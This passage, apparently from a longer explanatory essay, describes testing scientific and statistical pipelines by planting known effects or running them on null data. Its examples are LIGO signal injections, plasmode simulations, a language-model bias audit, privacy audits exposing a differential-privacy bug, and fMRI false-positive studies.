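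The third kind of injection moved the mirrors to simulate steady tones from 15 spinning neutron stars, at frequencies from 12 to 1,991 hertz. The analysis recovered all but the 12-hertz tone, which was too weak to detect above the detector noise. The recovered tones lagged behind the injected ones by a phase proportional to frequency, as a constant delay would cause. The delay, about 150 microseconds, came from the injection system, so the small error was in the planted signals rather than the detectors. The phases also confirmed that neither detector's calibration had the wrong sign, which would have inverted its signal relative to the other's.

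Injections can also show whether data cleaning removes real signals. LIGO's analysts discard stretches of data when auxiliary sensors, such as microphones and seismometers, register a disturbance. If one of these sensors also responded to gravitational waves, this rule would discard real detections. To check for this, the operators injected three sets of 12 very loud signals at both sites and examined thousands of auxiliary channels. Only channels obviously linked to the arm-length measurement responded, and the analysts excluded those from the cleaning rules.

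### One signal found and one missed

LIGO continued the practice in later runs. Tau and Whelan (2025), in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, searched data from the third run for two injected signals. Both imitated the signal from a neutron star orbiting a companion, much like Scorpius X-1, a bright X-ray source that physicists consider a promising target. Although the exact settings of the injections were available, Tau and Whelan searched ranges about as wide as those in a real search for Scorpius X-1.

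Their method combines data over a limited span of time, the coherence time. With a longer span, a true signal stands out more, while a chance fluctuation usually does not. In the band that contained the first signal, two candidates passed the initial threshold. One of them weakened when Tau and Whelan lengthened the span, so they dismissed it. The other grew stronger at every step and turned out to be the injection:

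| Property | Injected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (hertz) | 234.5670 | 234.5670 |
| Orbital period (seconds) | 83,941.2000 | 83,941.2007 |
| Size of orbit (light-seconds) | 2.3500 | 2.3498 |
| Amplitude (× 10⁻²⁵) | 1.18 | 1.09 |

The amplitude came out about 8% too low, and the other values agree almost exactly.

The second signal was about half as strong and lay between 890 and 895 hertz, where a search needs far more computing. To limit computing time, Tau and Whelan used a coherence time of 300 seconds there, compared with 4,200 seconds for the first signal, and no candidate passed the threshold. They then searched only at the signal's true parameters, with coherence times of up to 4,800 seconds. This showed that the signal was present in the data and that their method could in principle detect it. Searching the whole band with coherence times that long would take about 350,000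 processor-days, more than 35,000 times the computing time of the search they ran.

The miss therefore came from the computing budget, not a bug. The search would probably miss a real neutron star at that frequency and strength for the same reason, and the physicists couldn't check afterwards because they wouldn't know the star's true settings.

### Where to insert the plant

As in the probe example, a planted effect tests only the steps that come after it. LIGO's physicists also make software injections, adding a fake signal to recorded data. These test the search program but not the mirror controls or the electronics. As Tau and Whelan point out, hardware injections also enter before the data are cleaned and prepared.

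This limit is useful for finding a fault. If a pipeline misses an effect planted at the start, the researcher can insert the same effect at successively later stages until the pipeline finds it. The fault then lies between the last insertion point that failed and the first that worked. The researcher with the one-row shift in her labels, for example, would get these results:

| Where she inserts the effect | Steps it passes through | Result |
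|---|---|---|
| In the files of activations and labels | Joining, training, scoring | Missed |
| In the joined table in memory | Training, scoring | Found |

Together, the two results indicate that the fault is in the script that joins the files. In a longer pipeline, she can start in the middle and keep halving the suspect part, which takes four rounds to isolate one step out of 16. If there are several faults, she will find the last one in the sequence first, and must repair it before searching again.

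The planted effect must be strong enough that a sound pipeline would almost never miss it, or else a chance miss will look like a fault in the pipeline. It must also have the form a real effect would have at the stage where it is inserted. For example, if a cleaning step halves every signal, an effect inserted after that step at its original size would be twice as strong as a real one, and the recovery rate would be too high.

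LIGO uses its hardware injections, made by moving a mirror, to check for this kind of mismatch. For each of the 19 injected signals that the search found, Biwer and colleagues added 50 copies to the recorded data at nearby times and compared their signal-to-noise ratios with that of the original. The hardware and software injections agreed, except for the signal near the noise burst. This agreement justifies making only a few hardware injections, which disturb the detector, and using very large numbers of software injections, which only take computing time, to measure what share of mergers LIGO's search would find.

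### Real patients with invented outcomes

Suppose a statistician wants to test a method for estimating whether a drug prevents hospital admissions. The statistician can keep the patients' characteristics from real health records and replace the outcomes with artificial ones that depend on the drug in a known way. Adding a known effect to the real outcomes would not be enough, because they already reflect the drug's actual effect, which nobody knows.

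This technique is plasmode simulation. Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, trace the word to a 1967 paper by Cattell and Jaspers. They also describe a laboratory version, in which biologists randomly split samples from one population into two groups and add a known amount of a gene's transcript. The statistical version needs no laboratory:

1. Draw patients at random from the real records, together with all their covariates, such as age, diagnoses and earlier prescriptions.
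2. Choose a formula that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment, and set the treatment effect to a known value. The other coefficients can come from a fit to the real data.
3. Use the formula to generate a new outcome for every patient.
4. Run the method on the result and compare its estimate with the planted effect.
5. Repeat the first four steps, typically 500 or 1,000 times.

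This approach has the advantage that researchers don't have to model how hundreds of covariates depend on one another. They still have to choose how the outcome depends on the covariates, and this choice can decide which method looks best. Schreck and colleagues warn that when a study compares several methods, the one closest to the formula used to generate the outcome has an advantage. For instance, if the formula's coefficients come from a technique that sets most of them to zero, methods that assume most effects are zero will do well. The planted effect then shares an assumption with the pipeline, as a vector planted along one fixed direction does in the probe example.

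How a study samples patients can also matter, and few studies explain their approach. Schreck and colleagues list four studies that drew samples of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000 from the same set of 49,653 patients, and none of the four gave a reason.

A plasmode also isn't certain to give better answers than fully simulated data. Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, compared how well the two approaches estimate the typical error of a linear regression in cases where they knew the truth. Full simulation is naturally best when its assumptions are correct. When the assumptions were wrong, the better approach depended on the number of variables and on how far the assumptions were from the truth. For plasmodes, they recommend drawing small samples in which no patient appears twice.

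### How a plasmode can make a sound method look biased

A bad plasmode can also make a method that works appear to fail. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a popular design for testing estimates of treatment effects. In that design, each patient drawn from the records keeps the treatment they actually received, and only the outcome is simulated. This seems attractive because it preserves the real relationship between patients' characteristics and their treatment.

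Many methods for estimating treatment effects use the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Inverse probability weighting weights each treated patient in proportion to 1 divided by this probability, so that treated patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment also represent the many similar patients who didn't receive it.

Consider a small trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, so that every propensity score is 1/2 and each treated patient counts double. Under treatment, the four patients would score 10, 10, 20 and 20, an average of 15. By chance, the coin assigns treatment to the two patients who would score 20. The weighted estimate of the average is then

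(2 × 20 + 2 × 20) / 4 = 20

In a single trial, this is ordinary bad luck. Over many repetitions with new coin flips, the estimates average 15, so the method is unbiased.

If a statistician builds a plasmode from these four patients and keeps each patient's original treatment, the patients who would score 10 are never treated in any simulated dataset. The estimates therefore average 20 however many datasets the statistician generates. The method appears to be biased upward by 5 points, but the error comes from repeating one unlucky treatment assignment in every dataset.

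For *n* patients, Shaw and colleagues give the apparent bias as

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ (*A*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) / *g*ᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is the expected outcome of patient *i* under treatment, *A*ᵢ is 1 if the patient was treated and 0 otherwise, and *g*ᵢ is the propensity score. If treatment is assigned afresh each time, *A*ᵢ equals *g*ᵢ on average and *B* averages out to zero. When every patient's *A*ᵢ is frozen, *B* stays at whatever value the original assignment gave it. It shrinks as the number of patients grows, but only as fast as the standard error does, so a larger dataset does not solve the problem.

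The remedy is to draw only the covariates from the records, generate a new treatment for each patient from the propensity scores, and then generate the outcome. Shaw and colleagues compared the two designs with 100,000 simulated datasets in each case. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true effect.

| Method | Continuous outcome, 1,000 patients: treatment kept | Same: treatment regenerated | Rare outcome, 10,000 patients: treatment kept | Same: treatment regenerated |
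|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on the propensity score | −18.0% | 0.9% | 8.5% | −0.1% |
| Inverse probability weighting | −7.3% | 0.2% | 9.4% | −0.1% |
| Regression with the correct formula | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A reader who saw only the results with treatment kept would conclude that regression is far better than the other two methods. Regression avoids the problem because it has the correct formula for the outcome and can extrapolate to the missing combinations of patient and treatment. For weighting with the rare outcome, the apparent bias was about three-quarters of a standard error, enough to reduce a 95% interval's coverage to roughly 88%.

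The damage from keeping the original treatments depends on chance in the original data and can be small. With 10,000 patients and a continuous outcome, the apparent bias of weighting was 0.1%. Shaw and colleagues also built plasmodes from the health records of people starting treatment for depression. When 5% of patients had the outcome, weighting had an apparent bias of 1.2% with the original treatments and −0.2% with regenerated ones, and its intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time in both designs. Regenerating the treatments hardly changed their correlations with the covariates, so the safer design lost little realism in this dataset.

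### Planting bias in a language model's answers

Like the medical statisticians, researchers who audit language models have no ground truth for the real answers they study. They ask whether a model treats people who combine two identities, such as Muslim women, differently from what its treatment of each identity alone would predict, but nobody knows which combinations it treats this way.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, argue that a common criterion in these audits gives wrong answers even with unlimited data. The criterion flags a combination when its answers lie further from a reference point than those for either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, and simply adds the two effects for a Muslim woman. Anxiety and depression are separate scales, so the shifts are at right angles,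 and by Pythagoras her distance from the reference is

√(3² + 4²) = 5

Because 5 is more than 3 or 4, the criterion flags Muslim women, although the two identities do not interact. An interaction would be a departure from the sum of the two shifts, for example if the model placed Muslim women 1.5 points away from it. Rahul and colleagues prove that two shifts of equal length that only add up satisfy the criterion whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. At larger angles the shifts partly cancel, and the criterion can miss a real interaction.

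Their alternative, the Additive Intersectional Screen, predicts each combination's answers by adding up the separate effects of its identities. It flags a combination if its average answers are too far from this prediction. To compare the two approaches, they needed answers with realistic noise and a known set of interactions, so they built a plasmode.

Rahul and colleagues began with 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. Language models answered 82 questionnaire items about every persona. The researchers then rebuilt three models' answers without interactions between identities. For each persona, they started from the overall average and added the average shift for each of the six identities. They then added back the difference between this sum and the model's real answer, with a random sign.

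Randomly flipping the sign of each leftover removes the interactions. If the model rated everyone in a subgroup 1.5 points above the sum, each leftover would contain that 1.5 plus some individual noise. After the random flips, about half the personas have +1.5 and half have −1.5, so the subgroup's average returns to the sum. The flips preserve the separate effects of the six identities and the size of each persona's noise. Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction by shifting everyone in a chosen subgroup by a known amount.

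The check used 150 generated datasets, with 738 subgroups tested in each. Each subgroup was defined by a pair of identities. The planted interactions were as large as one standard deviation of the residuals. The table gives the results for scores on nine traits.

| Test | False flags per dataset, nothing planted | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct, after planting |
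|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, compared with shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 47.9% | 6% |
| Usual criterion, repaired null | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32.4% | 99% |
| Additive Intersectional Screen | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84.4% | 99% |

The first row shows that null data can produce false flags when they lack more than the effect of interest. Auditors often judge significance by shuffling the identities among the personas, which removes both the interactions and the separate effect of every identity. Real answers contain those separate effects, so many subgroups look extreme in comparison. The repaired null removes only the interactions, which almost eliminates the false flags.

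The usual criterion still missed two-thirds of the planted interactions, and Rahul and colleagues found out why by changing the direction of the planted shift. When a shift of 0.4 standard deviations was in the same direction as the sum of the two separate effects, the repaired criterion detected 43% of the interactions and the new method detected 38%. When the same shift was at right angles to that sum, the repaired criterion detected none and the new method detected 53%. A detection curve for only one direction would have given a misleading picture of the criterion.

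### When rounding puts effects into null data

The datasets in the table contain continuous numbers, but the language models answered on scales of four or five whole numbers. Rounding the rebuilt answers to such a scale can create interactions that nobody planted. Suppose the underlying score is 2.2, each of two identities adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 become a 3. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so only the combination has an effect on the rounded answer.

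With rounded answers, the new method raised at least one false flag in 20.0% of the datasets, compared with a target of 5%. This rate excludes flags in subgroups where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction (about three per dataset on average). Rahul and colleagues had fixed the cutoff for these exclusions in their code before running the benchmark, but their published plan did not mention it and counted every flag as false. They also report the rate under the published plan, which is 40.0%.

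They also ran a control to check whether the method or the data was at fault. They kept the rounded noise but adjusted the expected answers so that the identities' effects added up exactly. The method then gave a false positive in 4.7% of 2,600 datasets. The statistical test was therefore working properly, and the supposedly null data had contained real interactions on the answer scale. This can happen whenever null data are made from real data, because a later processing step may restore an effect that an earlier step removed.

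### Who built the benchmark

Rahul and colleagues designed both the new method and the benchmark on which it wins. Their finding that the usual criterion produces false flags is more secure than the 84% recovery rate, because the geometry of the 3-4-5 example predicts false flags for any data in which identities have separate effects. The recovery rate depends more on what they planted. For that comparison, they planted the combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation that their own method had flagged in real answers. They acknowledge this and say the comparison shows realistic structure "rather than a fair contest".

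Other results in the study are less one-sided. A standard regression that tests each questionnaire item separately, with error estimates that allow for unequal noise, found 76% of the same planted interactions with almost as few false alarms. When the whole interaction was in a single item, this regression found 97% and the new method 53%, although only about half of the regression's flags were correct. On rounded answers with interactions of two standard deviations, the usual criterion with its repaired null found 69% and the new method 78%, but 98% of the criterion's flags were correct, compared with 72% of the new method's. At one standard deviation, the criterion found 5% and the new method 30%.

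The choice of method matters a lot in real audits. Across 13 openly available language models, the new method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups and the usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52, but both methods flagged only about nine of the same subgroups. When Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit of five models with 5,000 new personas, about half of the new method's flags appeared again. The smaller sample may explain some of the flags that did not reappear. The team recommends confirming any single flagged subgroup with a statistical model designed for ordered categories, because real answers are whole numbers.

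## Planting a training record to expose a privacy bug

Software that trains models on private data should prevent anyone who inspects the finished model from telling whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An auditor can test this by planting a record and trying to detect it in the model. Unlike in the earlier examples, detecting the planted record too often means the software has a fault. In 2022, a team at Google used this method to refute the privacy claim of a published training program, even though the program's underlying method had a mathematical proof of privacy.

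### What the guarantee says

Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change these probabilities. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that *D*′ has one extra record. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

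P(model trained on *D*′ is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(model trained on *D* is in *S*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance, 10⁻⁵ in the case below.

Suppose an auditor looks at a model and guesses whether its training data included the extra record. Let *S* be the set of models for which the auditor guesses "included". The first probability is then the true positive rate (TPR), which is the recovery rate for the planted record. The second is the false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging the inequality gives

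(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

The guarantee therefore limits the recovery rate. With ε = 0.21, e^ε is 1.23, so correct guesses of "included" can be at most about 1.23 times as common as false ones, whatever method the auditor uses.

### From guesses to a lower bound on ε

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this reasoning in reverse. If an auditor measures a ratio of 10, then ε must be at least ln 10, or 2.3, whatever the proof says. In outline, an audit with one planted record has five steps:

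1. Choose a record and make two datasets, one with it and one without.
2. Train many models on each dataset.
3. For every model, compute the loss on the planted record. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the record's label, and it tends to be lower if the model trained on that record.
4. Guess "included" whenever the loss is below a fixed threshold, and count the true and false positives.
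5. Take a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR, and compute ε from those.

The confidence limits matter because the raw ratio is unreliable when there are few trials. If the auditor gets one true positive and no false positives, the ratio is infinite, but a couple more trials could bring it down to 1. The limits also cap the ε an audit can report. With 500 models of each kind and every guess correct, Jagielski and colleagues calculate limits of 98.9% and 1.1% at 99% confidence, which gives ε = 4.54. An audit of that size can't report a higher figure even for software with no privacy, just as 20 successes out of 20 can't establish a miss rate of zero.

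Jagielski and colleagues studied how much the proofs for a standard private training method could be improved. For some common settings, their lower bounds came within a factor of about ten of the proven upper bounds. A lower bound above the proven upper bound would mean that the proof or the code is wrong.

### One mislabelled digit

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found such a contradiction in a method called backpropagation clipping. Its inventors had released their code, which trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this result outperformed the state of the art by a factor of 30.

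The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Tramèr and colleagues took one more digit from the separate test images, gave it a wrong label and drew a small checkerboard in its corner. A model is unlikely to predict the wrong label for this marked digit unless it trained on it, whereas it can classify an ordinary digit correctly without having seen it.

The researchers trained 100,000 models with the planted digit and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had trained on the digit when its loss on the digit was below 2.64.

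| | Trained with the digit | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Guesses of "included" | 4,922 (true positives) | 174 (false positives) |
| Confidence limit per 100,000 | at least 4,491 | at most 274 |

The limits are far from the observed counts because Tramèr and colleagues allowed a chance of less than one in ten billion that either limit is wrong. The lower bound on ε follows directly:

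(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 = 16.39

ln 16.39 = 2.797

So ε is above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed 0.21. If the claim had been true, the true positive rate could have been at most 339 per 100,000 at a false positive rate of 274 per 100,000.

The attack was weak by ordinary standards. It missed the digit in 95% of the models that had trained on it, and its guesses across both groups were right only 52.4% of the time. An algorithm with ε = 0.21 allows up to 55.2% accuracy, so an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The violation appears in the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, at a threshold so strict that false positives are rare.

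### Choosing the plant without biasing the result

To choose the digit, Tramèr and colleagues tried the first 25 test images, training 1,000 models with each one and 1,000 with none, and kept the image that gave the highest lower bound. They then trained another 2,000 models, half of them with the chosen digit, and tried every possible threshold to find the best ratio.

They discarded all these pilot models before the main experiment. The image that scored best out of 25 did so partly because it was easier to detect and partly by luck, and the same is true of the best threshold. If they had counted the pilot models in the final result, that luck would have inflated the measured ratio and invalidated the confidence limits. Because the main experiment used new models, a bad choice of digit or threshold could weaken the bound but could not cause a false alarm.

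The main experiment was also much larger than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence. A rough calculation supports their estimate. At the rates they observed, 500 models of each kind would produce about 25 true positives and one false positive. The lower confidence limit on the true positive rate would then be about 2.8%, and the upper limit on the false positive rate about 1.5%. Their ratio is 1.9, which is above the 1.23 permitted by ε = 0.21.

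At two models a minute on one graphics processor, training 1,000 models takes about eight hours. That excludes the 28,000 pilot models used to choose the digit, so an auditor with little computing time would have to use a less carefully chosen one. Larger networks take far more computation to train, and later work has tried to reduce the number of runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an audit that uses only one.

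### Noise that was 4,096 times too small

The audit showed that something was wrong but not what. To find the cause, Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code.

A network learns by repeatedly computing a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Private training limits how far any single example can move the gradient, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit, called the sensitivity. Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, limited each layer's input to a maximum size of *C*₁ and the error signal coming back from the next layer to a maximum size of *C*₂. They proved that one example can then move the layer's gradient by at most *C*₁ · *C*₂.

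In the settings that Tramèr and colleagues audited, *C*₁ was 1 and *C*₂ was 0.01, so the sensitivity was 0.01. But the code divided this by 4,096, the batch size (the number of examples processed together), so it added noise suited to a sensitivity of about 0.0000024.

The division is wrong because the program averages the loss over the batch of 4,096 examples before it limits each example's error signal to 0.01. Averaging has already shrunk the signal by a factor of 4,096, and the signal may still be as large as 0.01 after the limit is applied. The division, which accounts for each example's 1/4,096 share of the average, therefore makes the same allowance a second time. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other privacy software.

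The bug also explains the excellent accuracy, because noise makes private training less accurate and this program added very little. Stevens and colleagues reported better accuracy than the previous best method on three image collections, including increases from 98.1% to 98.7% on MNIST and from 66.2% to 74.0% on the harder CIFAR-10, with a lower ε each time. They plausibly suggested that their way of limiting gradients might improve the ratio of signal to noise. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected the sensitivity, the accuracy fell significantly. No accuracy test could have exposed the bug, because it improves accuracy. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise to match their theory.

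A check that takes much less computation would also have caught the bug. If one example can move the gradient by at most *s*, a batch of 4,096 examples can't produce a gradient larger than 4,096 · *s*. With the value of *s* in the code, that limit is 0.01, and the program's gradients exceeded it. This check needs no planted record or extra models, but the auditor has to know which quantity to look at, whereas the planted digit exposed the bug without any knowledge of the code.

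### Why a missed plant proves nothing

Differential privacy must hold for every possible record and every way of guessing whether that record was in the training data, so one record that an auditor detects too often refutes it. If the auditor had failed to detect the digit, another digit might still have been detectable, or the same digit might have been detectable with a better test than a threshold on the loss. Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that a failed attack would not have confirmed the model's privacy.

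Jagielski and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, limiting each example's gradient but adding no noise. Such training has no finite ε, so the right answer was known in advance. The standard plant, images with a pattern in the corner and a changed label, gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11. An auditor who took that figure as an estimate would have rated training with no privacy guarantee as more private than training with Stevens and colleagues' code, for which the claimed ε was 0.21.

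The plant failed because it relied on large gradients, which the limits cut down. Jagielski and colleagues designed a better one that pushes the model in the direction where it varies least from one training run to the next, so that a small push stands out. For some common settings, their attacks gave lower bounds about ten times higher than earlier methods did.

An audit therefore needs its own known-answer check. Before treating a low result as reassuring, the auditor should put the same plant through the same training program with the noise switched off. If the result is still low, the plant is too weak to test the version with noise.

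Even a successful audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so the buggy program's true ε could be far above 2.79. In Stevens and colleagues' proof, the privacy loss from a training step grows with the square of the sensitivity, so a 4,096-fold error in the sensitivity multiplies the loss by almost 17 million. The losses also add up over the program's 25 passes through the training images. For the whole run, their formulas guarantee only an upper bound on ε of more than 4,000, which is no protection in practice.

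### Comparing the inside of two runs

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of this kind work poorly on complicated software. The outputs have too many dimensions to compare without huge numbers of runs, someone has to design a good attack, and a failure does not show which part of the program is at fault. Their alternative, Re:cord-play, looks inside the program and needs only two runs.

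Most private programs alternate between ordinary code and a few standard functions that add noise. The tool first runs the program on a dataset *D* and records the input, declared sensitivity and output of each call to a noise function. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset *D*′, which differs by one record. Whenever the program calls a noise function in this second run, the tool records the new input but returns the output from the first run.

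Because the tool returns the old output, the rest of the program receives the same noisy results in both runs and should behave identically. If it takes a different path or uses different settings, private data have leaked into code that should not depend on them. The tool also compares the two inputs to each noise function and checks that they differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

In one of the paper's examples, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a declared sensitivity of 1. The input to the noise function is 6 with three records and 8 with four. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so the tool reports an error at that call. Inserting a plant at successive stages can also narrow down a fault, but this tool needs only two runs to check every noise function. It would probably have caught the batch-size bug too, since almost any added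 digit would move the gradient by more than 0.0000024.

Cebere and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-source privacy libraries. The faults they found include these:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes extreme values from the data, then computes the result from the original copy |
| Diffprivlib | Uses a variable's lower bound twice instead of both bounds, so a range of 0 to 10 gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 100 |
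| Private-PGM | Declares too low a sensitivity for a score that one changed record can move by 4 |
| Synthcity | Adds no noise at all under one combination of settings |
| MOSTLY AI | Spends the privacy budget twice on some columns but reports it once |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records in training, although that number is meant to be private |

The original research code behind the Private-PGM function had the correct value of 4, and someone seems to have introduced the error when moving the code to the new package.

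The paper reports 13 violations, and Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, describe all 13 as previously unknown. However, the paper's summary table marks only 12 faults, in eight of the 12 libraries. One of these faults, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software overstate its privacy loss, which is a bug but not a violation. The description "previously unknown" also needs some qualification, because Cebere himself had reported a similar problem in Opacus in 2022. The team generally stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the libraries may well contain more.

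### What the 2026 method assumes

Tramèr and colleagues needed only to run the training program and look at the resulting models. Re:cord-play requires access to the code and control over its random numbers, because otherwise the two runs could differ by chance. It therefore can't test programs that draw randomness from special hardware, and it is difficult to use on programs that run on many machines at once.

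The basic version also assumes that the noise functions are correct. If an auditor doesn't trust one of them, an extended version runs that function many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates the privacy loss from the outputs. This is a statistical audit like the earlier ones, but it tests only one small part of the program. The extended version exposed the double spending in MOSTLY AI.

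A person also has to mark the noise functions and list the values that should stay the same in both runs. In Synthcity, for example, the tool found a leak through a private value in an "if" statement because the auditors had placed a check on it. An auditor who didn't suspect that value might have missed the leak.

A report from the tool points to a specific error in the code, though not necessarily one that an outsider could exploit, since a program might compute something from private data and never use it. Detecting the planted digit, by contrast, showed that the finished models leaked and gave a lower bound on how much.

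A clean result does not prove that a program is free of privacy bugs, because it covers only the pair of datasets that the auditor chose and the path that the program took through its code. Cebere and colleagues showed how much the choice of record matters by planting infinite values and NaN, the marker that programs use for an undefined number. A typical safeguard checks whether a value is above the permitted maximum, but this comparison is always false for NaN, so the value passes through. Most of the implementations they tested this way mishandled such records, and only Google's library handled them consistently.

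## Running the whole analysis on data that contain no effect

The privacy audit measured its false positive rate on the 100,000 models trained without the planted digit. Any pipeline's false positive rate can be measured in the same way, by running it on many datasets that contain no effect. With a significance threshold of 5%, a sound pipeline should report an effect in about 5% of them.

The null run has to include the choices analysts make along the way. If an analyst runs three independent tests and reports whichever is significant, the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, even though each test alone has a rate of 5%. Checking the tests one at a time would not reveal this.

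### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Software then tests whether each voxel's signal changes when the person performs a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran this procedure on a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in 10-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling.

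At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels showed a significant response to the photographs, and a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay inside the brain cavity. At that threshold, about eight voxels in 8,064 would pass by chance, and about 130 in a typical scan of 130,000 voxels. Because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, false positives tend to form clusters, which makes them look more like real activity.

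Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two corrections for multiple tests. One limits the chance of even a single false positive in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither correction left any significant voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 fMRI papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

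A scan of one dead salmon shows that uncorrected analyses can produce false findings, but it can't show how often corrected analyses do. A dead fish also has no pulse, breathing or spontaneous brain activity, so its scan lacks much of the noise in a scan of a living brain.

### Living brains and invented tasks

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) solved both problems by using scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner without a task. They invented a schedule of tasks and analysed the scans as if people had followed it. Brain activity should match such a schedule only by chance. *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the study with 396 people, lists four of these schedules. One alternates 10 seconds of activity with 10 seconds of rest, and another has events of 1 to 4 seconds at irregular intervals.

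The researchers drew random groups of people, prepared the data as each of three widely used packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) recommends, and ran the packages' standard analyses. Some analyses tested whether a group showed activity during the invented task, and others tested whether two groups differed. The researchers ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in all, and counted an analysis as a false positive if it reported an effect anywhere in the brain.

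Many fMRI studies look for clusters, because testing each voxel separately misses weak effects. The software first keeps every voxel whose *p*-value is below an initial threshold, such as 0.01, and then tests whether any connected group of them is larger than noise would produce. The table draws on the 2015 version and on NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a blog page by Nichols.

| Method | Null analyses with a false positive |
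|---|---|
| Each voxel separately, with correction | Usually 5% or less |
| Cluster size, initial threshold 0.001 | Usually above 5%, but far lower than with 0.01 |
| Cluster size, initial threshold 0.01 | Up to 60% |
| Initial threshold 0.001 and a fixed minimum size of about 80 mm³ | 50–90% for most programs |
| Permutation test | About 5%, with exceptions for single groups |

The target error rate was 5% for every method except the fixed minimum cluster size, which is a rule of thumb with no known error rate. The salmon's 81 mm³ cluster would have met that minimum.

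According to *Cluster failure*, the main cause was a wrong assumption about noise. The standard formula for cluster size assumes that the correlation between two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, some correlation persists over much longer distances, so noise forms large clusters more often than the formula predicts. The error matters most with a loose initial threshold, because clusters are larger then. A test on simulated noise would have missed the error if the simulation used the same bell-shaped curve.

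Instead of using this formula, the permutation test for two groups reassigns people to the groups at random many times and records the largest cluster each time. It reports a cluster from the original groups only if that cluster is larger than 95% of the recorded ones.

### When the null data are not quite null

Some critics objected that because everyone in a group had the same invented schedule, the "false" positives might reflect something that people really did at the same moments. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested this objection in *Cluster failure revisited* by giving each person a different random schedule. The false positive rates did not fall and, if anything, rose.

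The permutation test's false-positive rate also exceeded 5% in some single-group analyses, especially of scans from Oulu in Finland. Eklund and colleagues mapped the false clusters and found many near a large vein at the top of the brain. The invented schedules happened to correlate with signals from the vein in many people, and this appeared in the test as shared activity. The signal was real, but it did not come from the brain's response to a task. Comparisons between two groups were unaffected because both groups had the same artefact.

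Cleaning the scans and testing for both increases and decreases brought the permutation test's false positive rate to about 5%. The researchers first had to retrain the cleaning program on hand-labelled examples from the Oulu scans before using it on them. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's standard cluster method, so that method's false positives had another cause as well.

Resting scans can also make a method look better than it is. One FSL method, FLAME1, often had a false positive rate below 5% because it tends to overestimate how much people differ when none of them responds to the task. In real experiments, people respond by different amounts. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups that had performed the same task, FLAME1 had about the same false positive rate as FSL's ordinary method.

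### How many studies were affected

Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. In *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) replaced that sentence with one that referred to "a number of fMRI studies" and to the interpretation of weakly significant results. The journal had at first declined to publish the correction, saying that it concerned interpretation, not fact.

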